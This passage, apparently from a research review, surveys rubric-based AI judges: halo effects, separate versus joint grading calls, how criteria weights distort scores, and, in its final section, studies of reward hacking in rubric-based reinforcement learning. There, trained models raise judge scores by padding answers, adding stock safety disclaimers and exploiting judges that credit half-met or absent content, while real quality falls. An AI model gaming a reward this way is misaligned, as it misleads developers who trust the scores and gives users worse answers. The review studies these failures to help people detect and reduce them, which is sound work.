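Sunkavalli's pre-registered comparison suggested that AI judges show more halo than human raters. The human scores came from two sets of ASAP essays with separate marks for individual traits. Residual halo in these scores was between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8, for a pooled figure of 0.148. The AI judges' mean of 0.264 exceeded this by 0.116, just over the required margin of 0.10. But the AI figure came from Portuguese essays scored on five competencies, and the human figure from English essays scored on different traits, so the rubrics and essays could explain the gap as easily as the raters.

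So Sunkavalli had the eleven remaining judges score the same traits on the same English essays, and analysed people and models together.

| Essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, with no AI judge having a higher residual halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Only Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B exceeded the less halo-prone rater on set 8.

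This doesn't show that people are worse either. The same human raters had a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 in the joint analysis. This is probably because the joint analysis estimates quality from the ratings of eleven AI judges and only two people. If a person rates an essay higher overall than the models do, that person's residuals are positive on every trait, which counts as halo even if the person is right. When the two people are analysed alone, the estimates come from their own ratings, so less of this disagreement remains.

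Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and acknowledges that they might not have run it if that result had been different. They consider the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison with a pre-registered plan. For now, there is no good evidence that AI judges show a stronger halo effect than trained people.

### One call for each criterion, or one for all

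A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If a judge gives all its verdicts in one reply, the earlier verdicts become part of the input for the later ones. Separate calls remove this route. (Unlike whole-rubric scoring, a joint call still returns one verdict per criterion.)

In an exploratory test, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 Brazilian essays with a separate call for each competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. By the formula above, the five marks were equivalent to about 3 independent marks, up from about 2.2. The remaining correlation may come from skills that really go together, or from a general impression of the essay, which the judge still reads in full each time. It can't come from earlier verdicts in the same reply, because each reply covers only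 one competency.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scoring several criteria in one call hides conflicts between them. The benchmark has 425 questions about images, each with two AI answers. Doctoral students in computer science compared the answers on one criterion at a time, with three students per comparison. In 315 cases the better answer depended on the criterion. For example, one answer might describe more of the image but invent a detail.

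Xiong and colleagues gave four judges the criteria in separate calls and then all in one call. They measured how often a judge detected a trade-off, meaning that its preference differed between at least two criteria on which the students' preferences also differed. They also measured how often its verdicts on individual criteria matched the students'. The table shows both as percentages, with separate calls before the arrow and joint calls after it.

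| Judge | Trade-offs noticed, open-ended tasks | Trade-offs noticed, reasoning tasks | Correct verdicts, open-ended tasks | Correct verdicts, reasoning tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 66.0 → 38.8 | 84.4 → 58.7 | 69.6 → 64.9 | 69.8 → 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 → 60.7 | 78.9 → 82.6 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 77.4 → 79.6 |
| o4-mini | 64.6 → 58.7 | 83.5 → 77.1 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 80.9 → 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 → 62.6 | 75.9 → 56.9 | 63.7 → 67.1 | 73.1 → 71.0 |

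The judges detected fewer trade-offs in joint calls in seven of the eight comparisons. The drop was largest for GPT-4o. The exception was GPT-5, the newest of the four judges, which detected slightly more trade-offs on reasoning tasks. The prompt for the joint calls included an instruction not to let one verdict influence another, but this did not prevent the effect.

In one example, a user asks for the age of a man in a photograph as a single ten-year bracket. One answer gives "30s" but adds unsupported details about period clothing. The other has no invented details but gives "late 30s to early 40s", which covers two brackets. When o4-mini judged each criterion in a separate call, it preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, as the students did. When it judged both in one call, it criticized the second answer's age range under each criterion and preferred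 the first answer on both, and the invented clothing details didn't count.

On open-ended tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected fewer trade-offs in joint calls, where it graded all the criteria together, but gave more correct verdicts. Seeing the whole list may help a judge distinguish what each criterion covers, for instance that a missing detail belongs under completeness and not under factual accuracy.

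### Accuracy and cost on ordinary answers

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared separate and joint calls on a larger and more typical sample of 1,021 pieces of work from seven benchmarks, including chemistry answers, health conversations, essays by English learners and chatbot dialogues. Three AI judges from their developers' cheaper ranges graded everything both ways. The sample required 5,003 verdicts, which they compared with human labels.

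| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of separate calls | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost of joint calls | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Accuracy of joint minus separate calls, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differ between separate and joint calls | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
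| Verdicts that change when a joint call is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Separate calls were not more accurate overall. Rao and Callison-Burch compared joint and separate calls for the three judges on each of nine samples, and accuracy differed significantly in only four of the 27 comparisons. Two of these favored joint calls, both on the learner essays, where Luna's exact matches with the human marks rose from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. In the other two, joint calls lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to Reddit questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on general assistant replies. After the main correction for multiple comparisons, only the two differences on the learner essays remained significant.

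Those gains may have more to do with severity than with halo. Luna marked the learner essays an average of 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 levels too low with joint calls. Gemini's marks also moved closer to the human ones, while DeepSeek's moved slightly further away and its accuracy didn't improve.

Switching between separate and joint calls did change many individual verdicts, but some of those changes were random, since repeating the same joint call also changed verdicts. In a matched comparison on about a tenth of the work, the share of verdicts that changed was 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points higher after a switch than after a repeat. The two kinds of run were eight days apart, so an update to one of the models could explain part of the difference.

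These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, who selected difficult pairs on which the criteria conflict. In an ordinary sample, an answer that is good in one way is usually good in others, so a halo effect often moves a verdict in the right direction. The effect is most harmful on mixed answers, such as a correct calculation followed by an unsafe dose. An average over ordinary answers can therefore hide the cases where independent verdicts matter most.

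Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests as joint calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch think the main reason is that a judge produces expensive output tokens for each criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for instructions repeated at the start of every request. The extra cost tends to grow with the length of the rubric. On dialogues with ten criteria each, Gemini's separate calls cost 2.47 times as much as its joint calls.

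The study also tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. One of them, Jev, reads all the criteria in one request and graded the entire sample for $0.063. Luna cost 16 times as much with joint calls and 29 times as much with separate ones. In 27 comparisons with the three AI judges using separate calls, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. But Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether the criteria in one request influence each other's verdicts, so Jev may also show a halo effect.

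Scoring all the criteria in one call may be good enough for a developer who only wants to rank models. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria in isolation, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Rubric-based training needs finer distinctions, because the real differences between one model's answers to the same prompt are often small, and a halo effect can then account for more of the difference in reward. The extra cost of separate calls is easier to justify in training and wherever a user relies on the verdict for each criterion.

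### What separate calls can't fix

Grading each criterion in a separate call prevents one verdict from influencing another, but it doesn't change how the formula combines the verdicts. Even if the judge gets every verdict right, the long bicarbonate answer with the dangerous dose still scores 12 points, while the short, safe one scores 9.

A halo can hide this problem. In a joint call, a judge that has just found the dose dangerous might also deny credit for the formula and for the remark about severity. The long answer would then drop from 12 points to 5, and the safe answer would win. But denying credit for those two items would be wrong, since the answer contains both, and a developer reading the scores would conclude that the model can't do the calculation. The halo could also work in the other direction. If the careful arithmetic led the judge to approve the dose as well, the long answer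 would score 17.

Separate calls make both mistakes less likely, so the dangerous answer keeps its 12 points. If an unsafe dose should cancel the credit for the formula, the developer has to write that dependence into the criteria or the rule that combines the verdicts.

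## Why do equal weights not give criteria equal influence?

Many developers avoid choosing the weights in a weighted sum by making them all equal, but equal weights don't give every property of an answer equal influence. If three criteria reward the same property, that property counts three times. A criterion also affects the score more when the judge clearly separates good answers from bad ones on it.

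### Counting one property several times

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. One answer says Paris, while the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins because two stylistic criteria together count for more than the one on factual correctness.

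Another of their examples concerns the effects of longer hours. One answer explains both benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, which earns credit under three overlapping criteria. If the rubric also has one criterion for benefits and one for drawbacks, the bare recommendation scores 3 out of 5 and the fuller answer 2 out of 5, even when everyone agrees that benefits, drawbacks and a recommendation matter equally.

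Overlap is hard to keep out of a rubric that a language model writes. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a model split broad criteria into narrower ones and reject any new criterion if existing ones cover at least 70% of its meaning. For a request to write a sales email about speeding up websites, this process produced 30 criteria. Criterion 21 requires the email to specify how a faster site can improve search rankings or visibility, and criterion 22 requires it to tell the recipient that a faster site can improve search rankings.

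Experts' weights can also be questionable. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's votes on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to have larger weights. This doesn't prove that the human experts were wrong, because GPT-5.5 played all five panel members.

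### Weights from comparisons of importance

A developer can ask a language model to assign the weights. When Yang and colleagues tried this, accuracy hardly improved, and on two of six benchmarks it fell. They suspected that weighing a whole list at once is too hard, so they asked GPT-4.1 to compare every pair of criteria and choose which one matters more for the prompt.

The model answers each question twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, because the order can sway it. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should have $\alpha$ times the weight of the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise the two should have equal weights. These ratios fill a table $A$, in which $a_{ij}$ is the desired weight of criterion $i$ divided by that of criterion $j$. The final weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the solution of

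$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

with the largest possible $\lambda$. Thomas Saaty introduced this method for human decisions in 1977.

Suppose the rubric for the capital question has only the three criteria mentioned above, and $\alpha$ is 3. Factual correctness ranks above the heading and the closing, which tie with each other. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the correct answer now wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But because the ratio is fixed, enough minor criteria can still outweigh an essential one. With four stylistic criteria instead of two, correctness would have only 3/7 of the total, and a wrong answer that met all four would win again.

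The comparisons can be inconsistent. Suppose the model judges correctness 3 times as important as detail, detail 3 times as important as the heading, and correctness 3 times as important as the heading. No weights can match all three ratios, because the first two imply that correctness is 9 times as important as the heading. The eigenvector gives compromise weights of 58%, 28% and 14%, which keep the order. If the model instead rates the heading above correctness, the three judgments are circular and no order fits them. Yang and colleagues measure such inconsistency by how far $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds the number of criteria. When the excess is too large, the model reconsiders every pair and can see its earlier reasons.

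They tested the weights on pairs of answers where the better answer was known. All methods used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly | Weights from paired comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
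| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

The gains over equal weights are consistent but modest, from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, which may slightly overstate the gains, although accuracy changed little once $\alpha$ was at least 2. When the model compared all pairs in a single request instead of one at a time, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights.

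The new weights also helped in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with reference answers and corrects for length, the small model Qwen2.5-3B had a win rate of 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights, and 23.5% after training with the new weights. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%. GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged these benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect its biases.

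The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of criteria. A rubric with 30 criteria needs 870 requests for one round, but the weights can be reused for every answer to that prompt. Yang and colleagues also warn that in fields such as medicine, the model may have too little domain knowledge to judge which criterion matters more.

### Weights from correlations

A criterion's importance is a separate problem from its overlap with other criteria. The instructions for the paired comparisons tell the model to rank a duplicate below a unique requirement, but this works only if the model notices the duplicate. Shen and colleagues instead calculate overlap from the scores. They compare overlapping criteria to two blood tests a doctor might read, CRP and ESR. Both indicate inflammation, so two raised results are not independent evidence.

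Their argument treats each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. Let $\mu_k$ be the average vote of criterion $k$ for the better answer, which they call its edge, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the votes' errors, which records how large the errors are and how far they coincide. With weights $w$, the better answer leads by $w^\top\mu$ on average, and the variance of that lead is $w^\top\Sigma w$. Under their assumptions, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is at most

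$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

A larger ratio therefore lowers the limit on the error rate. The ratio is largest when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which gives more weight to criteria with a large edge and less to criteria whose errors coincide with other criteria's errors.

Calculating $\mu$ requires examples with the better answer marked, which developers usually don't have. Shen and colleagues therefore whiten the votes, transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then weight the transformed votes equally. This is equivalent to weighting the original criteria in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones.

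In one example, two near-duplicate criteria have errors with a correlation of 0.9, and a third criterion is independent of both. All three have the same edge and the same error variance. Whitening gives each duplicate $1/\sqrt{1.9} \approx 0.73$ times the independent criterion's weight, while the best weight would be $1/1.9 \approx 0.53$ times. The last column below gives the ratio from the formula, scaled so that a single criterion has a ratio of 1.

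| Method | Each duplicate's share | Independent criterion's share | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 1.88 |
| Whitened weights | 30% | 41% | 2.00 |
| Best weights | 26% | 49% | 2.05 |
| Equal weights after deleting one duplicate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |

Three independent criteria would have a ratio of 3. No weights get close to that, because the second duplicate adds almost no information. Deleting it works as well as whitening. If all the criteria overlap to the same degree, as they might when a judge's general impression affects every verdict, equal weights are already the best available.

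Shen and colleagues tested the method on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and on 10,200 human preferences from a collection called PPE. Their splitting procedure produced the criteria, and the figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
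| Equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Whitened weights came first in every column. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, however, they beat the language model's weights by about three pairs, and most of the improvement over having no rubric came from the criteria. Poor criteria can lower accuracy by more than any of these weights can recover. When GPT-4o wrote a rubric without seeing sample answers, its accuracy on JudgeBench dropped to 42.9%.

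After training with whitened weights, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8% on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, compared with 81.3% with equal weights. Weights from a language model gave 80.6%, so in that case better accuracy on pairs of answers did not lead to a higher score after training. Yang and colleagues compared their own method with seven others and found whitening the strongest of the seven, at 77.2% on JudgeBench against 78.3% for paired comparisons.

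These averages can hide a weakness of whitening. The matrix in the formula describes only errors, but Shen and colleagues estimate it from scores without knowing which answers are better. Those scores also correlate because good answers tend to meet many criteria, so whitening can reduce the weight of two criteria that agree because both detect quality. It could also reduce the credit for criteria that correlate but each deserve full points, such as giving a safe dose and asking about allergies.

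### The case for keeping similar criteria

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep overlapping criteria in *Many Voices, One Reward*. They ask a language model to write criteria in five roles (a user, an expert in the field, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist), then pool the criteria and delete only word-for-word duplicates. They argue that if several roles independently ask for much the same thing, it is probably important, and merging the criteria would reduce its influence.

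One of their examples is a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric written from a single viewpoint gives 3 points for listing all the companies, which no reply could sensibly do. The pooled rubric gives 3 points for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and another 3 for acknowledging that the request is too broad. These two criteria are nearly the same and together account for 6 of the 25 points. The double counting helps here, because recognising that the request is unworkable is arguably the most important thing to get right.

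Fu and colleagues also had a language model merge the overlapping criteria. With Qwen2.5-3B as both rubric writer and judge, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2 and from 55.1% to 47.1% on JudgeBench, and larger models lost accuracy too. But the merging step also removed criteria that conflicted with others, so merging duplicates may explain little of the loss. The agreement between roles is also weaker evidence than agreement between five people, because one model fills all five roles and may repeat the same tendencies in each.

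The formula from Shen and colleagues shows when the argument holds. Suppose that in the worked case above, each duplicate has twice the edge of the independent criterion. The best weights are then almost equal, at 1.05 for each duplicate and 1 for the independent criterion. Equal weights have a ratio of 5.21, while whitened weights have 5.07. Whether double counting does harm therefore depends on how informative the repeated property is, which can't be determined from correlations alone. A developer who knows the property is important can still merge the criteria and give the merged one a large weight, so that anyone who reads the rubric can see the choice.

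### How the judge changes the weights

A rubric whose criteria don't overlap can still give them unequal influence. Some systems score each criterion by the judge's confidence instead of a yes or no. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, this score is the judge's log probability of replying "Yes" minus its log probability of replying "No". A score of 0 means the two replies are equally likely.

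The paper defines the reward gain $\Delta_k$ as the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for answers that really meet it, minus its average score for answers that don't. Meeting the criterion raises the total by $w_k\Delta_k$ on average, so two criteria with equal weights have equal influence only if their reward gains are equal. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the reward gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

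Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Their gap is the share of satisfactory answers the judge passes minus the share of unsatisfactory answers it passes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the judge caught only 14% of the overlong replies. If a rubric gave 5 points for not being too long, that judge would give those points to at least 86% of overlong replies. The gap would be at most 0.14, so the criterion would have the influence of at most 0.7 points.

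To see how the gaps affect a ranking, suppose answer $i$ meets more of the $K$ criteria than answer $j$. With equal weights, the difference between their scores splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the lead that answer $i$ would have over answer $j$ if every criterion had the average gap. $G_{ij}$ is the effect of the unequal gaps. It is positive if the gaps' differences from the average add up to more over the criteria that only $i$ meets than over those that only $j$ meets. $E_{ij}$ collects the differences between the judge's scores and its own average scores.

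Suppose three criteria have gaps of 24, 6 and 6, and the judge makes no random errors. Answer $i$ meets the two criteria with small gaps, and answer $j$ meets only the one with the large gap. The average gap is 12, so $B_{ij} = 12/3 = 4$. The unequal gaps contribute

$$G_{ij} = \frac{(6-12) + (6-12) - (24-12)}{3} = -8$$

The total is −4, so the answer that meets fewer criteria wins. In the experiments with Mistral-7B, the raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when $G_{ij}$ was positive and 86.44% when it was negative.

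Dividing each criterion's scores by its gap, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse. The researchers tested this with gaps calculated from the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives the percentage of groups of answers that each method put entirely in the right order. Its last column shows another remedy, which limits extreme scores.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equal gaps | Clipped scores |
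|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors. If the typical error is 3 points on every criterion, it becomes 0.125 on a criterion with a gap of 24 but 0.5 on one with a gap of 6. Equalising the gaps therefore removes $G_{ij}$ but makes $E_{ij}$ larger. The criteria on which the judge is least able to tell answers apart add the most noise, and the unequal gaps had been keeping their influence low.

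Clipping avoids the division. For each group of answers to a prompt, the method pools the scores on all criteria and splits them into a low cluster and a high one. It then takes the median of each cluster and moves any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer median. In the example with gaps of 24, 6 and 6, suppose answer $i$ scores −10, 3 and 3 and answer $j$ scores 14, −3 and −3. Answer $j$ has the higher total, 8 to −4. The medians are −3 and 3, so clipping changes the scores to −3, 3 and 3 for $i$ and 3, −3 and −3 for $j$. Answer $i$ then has the higher total, 3 to −3.

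The improvement in ranking was small in three of the four settings, but the gain in training was larger. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores, averaged over three runs.

These ranking tests define the right order by the number of criteria met. They therefore measure how well a method recovers that count, and a rubric that counts one property three times would pass. A separate test based its reference order on official weights, 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. Even so, scoring with those weights produced fewer correct rankings than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. Weights learned from labelled examples helped in nine of the ten, since they can account for the judge's gaps as well as the importance of each criterion.

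### One weight for every answer

Adjusting the weights corrects double counting only on average. Suppose two near-duplicate criteria carry 3 points each, but the property they describe should be worth 3 in total. Halving both weights gives the right credit to an answer that meets both, but an answer that meets only one gets 1.5 points when it should get almost 3. This error is rare: if each criterion holds for half of all answers and the correlation between them is 0.9, they disagree on only 5% of answers. Avoiding the error entirely would require a rule that gives 3 points for meeting either criterion or both, which no pair of weights can express.

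Adjusting the weights has a more serious limit in the case of the sales email. The user asked for the email to be as short as possible, but most of the 30 criteria reward adding something, such as a case study, a metaphor, statistics or the names of technologies. Reducing the weight of the two criteria on search rankings would stop one benefit from counting twice, but the score would still reward a longer email.

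Yang and colleagues' method and whitening both calculate one set of weights for each prompt and apply it to every answer. Lv and colleagues want the credit for one criterion to depend on another, which these weights still can't do. Changing the weights also did not stop the answers from getting worse in the medical training runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, whereas changing the combining rule reduced the damage.

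## Can a model's rubric score rise while its answers get worse?

Yes. The AI judge may award points that an answer hasn't earned, or the rubric may leave out much of what makes an answer good, even if the judge applies it correctly. Either problem can lead to reward hacking during training, where a model raises its reward without achieving what the developers wanted the reward to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

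They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models, and all their weights were positive. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. For evaluation only, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics and formula. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from different verdicts on the criteria.

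Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, where a fifth of its verdicts gave credit that the panel refused. The panel can be wrong too. When compared with about 3,200 human expert verdicts per subject, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75, so the panel was clearly better than GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-OSS-120B.

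### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject. Let $N_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ has just gained credit from the training judge, and let $J_k$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Then

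$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where the sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 4 and 3 points and the panel rejects the one worth 4, the rate is 4/12, or 33%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models were just as prone to the problem. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical runs of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

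The rate is a share, so it can rise when wrong credits become more common or when genuine improvements become less common. Both seem to have happened. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. On these measures, the model trained with the weaker judge got worse late in training but remained better than when it started.

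A panel of leading models is too expensive for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. For each answer, they calculate the average log probability that the model gives each token (a word or part of a word), once without the rubric and once with it:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

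On average, $\Delta$ is negative, and it approaches zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes with the rubric. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop training.

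### Half-met criteria and missing content

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. A language model sorted them by cause.

| What the training judge did | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---:|
| Accepted a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them | 36.0% |
| Treated something the answer left unstated as if it were there | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim | 29.4% |

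Partly met cases made up 32.9% of all the errors. In most of them, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. The judge had instructions to reject a criterion if any part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training.

These errors make it less reliable to merge two criteria into one, which is one of the few ways to express an interaction in a weighted sum. The bicarbonate rubric gives 4 points for explaining that the first dose corrects only part of the deficit in order to avoid the complications of overcorrection. An answer that calls the dose partial but gives no reason should get nothing, yet a judge that accepts half-met criteria gives it all 4 points. Splitting the criterion into two 2-point criteria makes the judge's task easier, but the same answer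 then gets 2 points for a statement that may be of little use without the reason.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges also give credit for content that is missing altogether, an error it calls Vacuous Credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The judge awards the points even though the model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions.

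To test how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The required content made surprisingly little difference to the verdicts, assuming GPT-5.5 removed all of it.

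Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with each of these judges. In both runs the training reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger models fell on a separate test set.

### When the judge is accurate and the answers still get worse

A better judge reduces these errors, but it doesn't guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the original model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

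The rubric-free judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On the factual correctness scale, a 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so the decline amounts to roughly one more wrong claim per answer.

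The better training judge limited the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the science model trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the original. The warning sign based on log probabilities, $\Delta$, can't detect this problem because it tracks the panel's rubric score rather than answer quality. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving until the last checkpoint.

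The size of the measured decline in answer quality depends on the rubric-free judges. They were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Many readers of medical advice would agree with those priorities, but they make a low rating for the trained model more likely. No physicians compared the two sets of answers.

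The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench conversations. Excluding ties, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model in 68% of comparisons, while judges not given it preferred the original in 57%. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

### Why it pays to add more

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encourage long answers because they mostly reward including something. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward containing a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, had 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

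During training, the share of presence-based credit that the model earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based credit fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can earn that credit with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

The bicarbonate rubric has the same imbalance. It gives all 22 of its positive points for including something, and its only penalty is for leaving out a warning. An answer could add a page of irrelevant or mistaken remarks about kidney disease without losing a point.

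The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that earned more presence-based credit tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more wrong claims (0.20). But presence-based credit had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers contain more errors mainly because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable.

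The disagreement is smaller on HealthBench, which gives 22.5% of its weight to absence-based criteria, and this fits the explanation. But physicians wrote those criteria and the model didn't train on them, so the weighting isn't the only difference. A proper test would train models on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to faults. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

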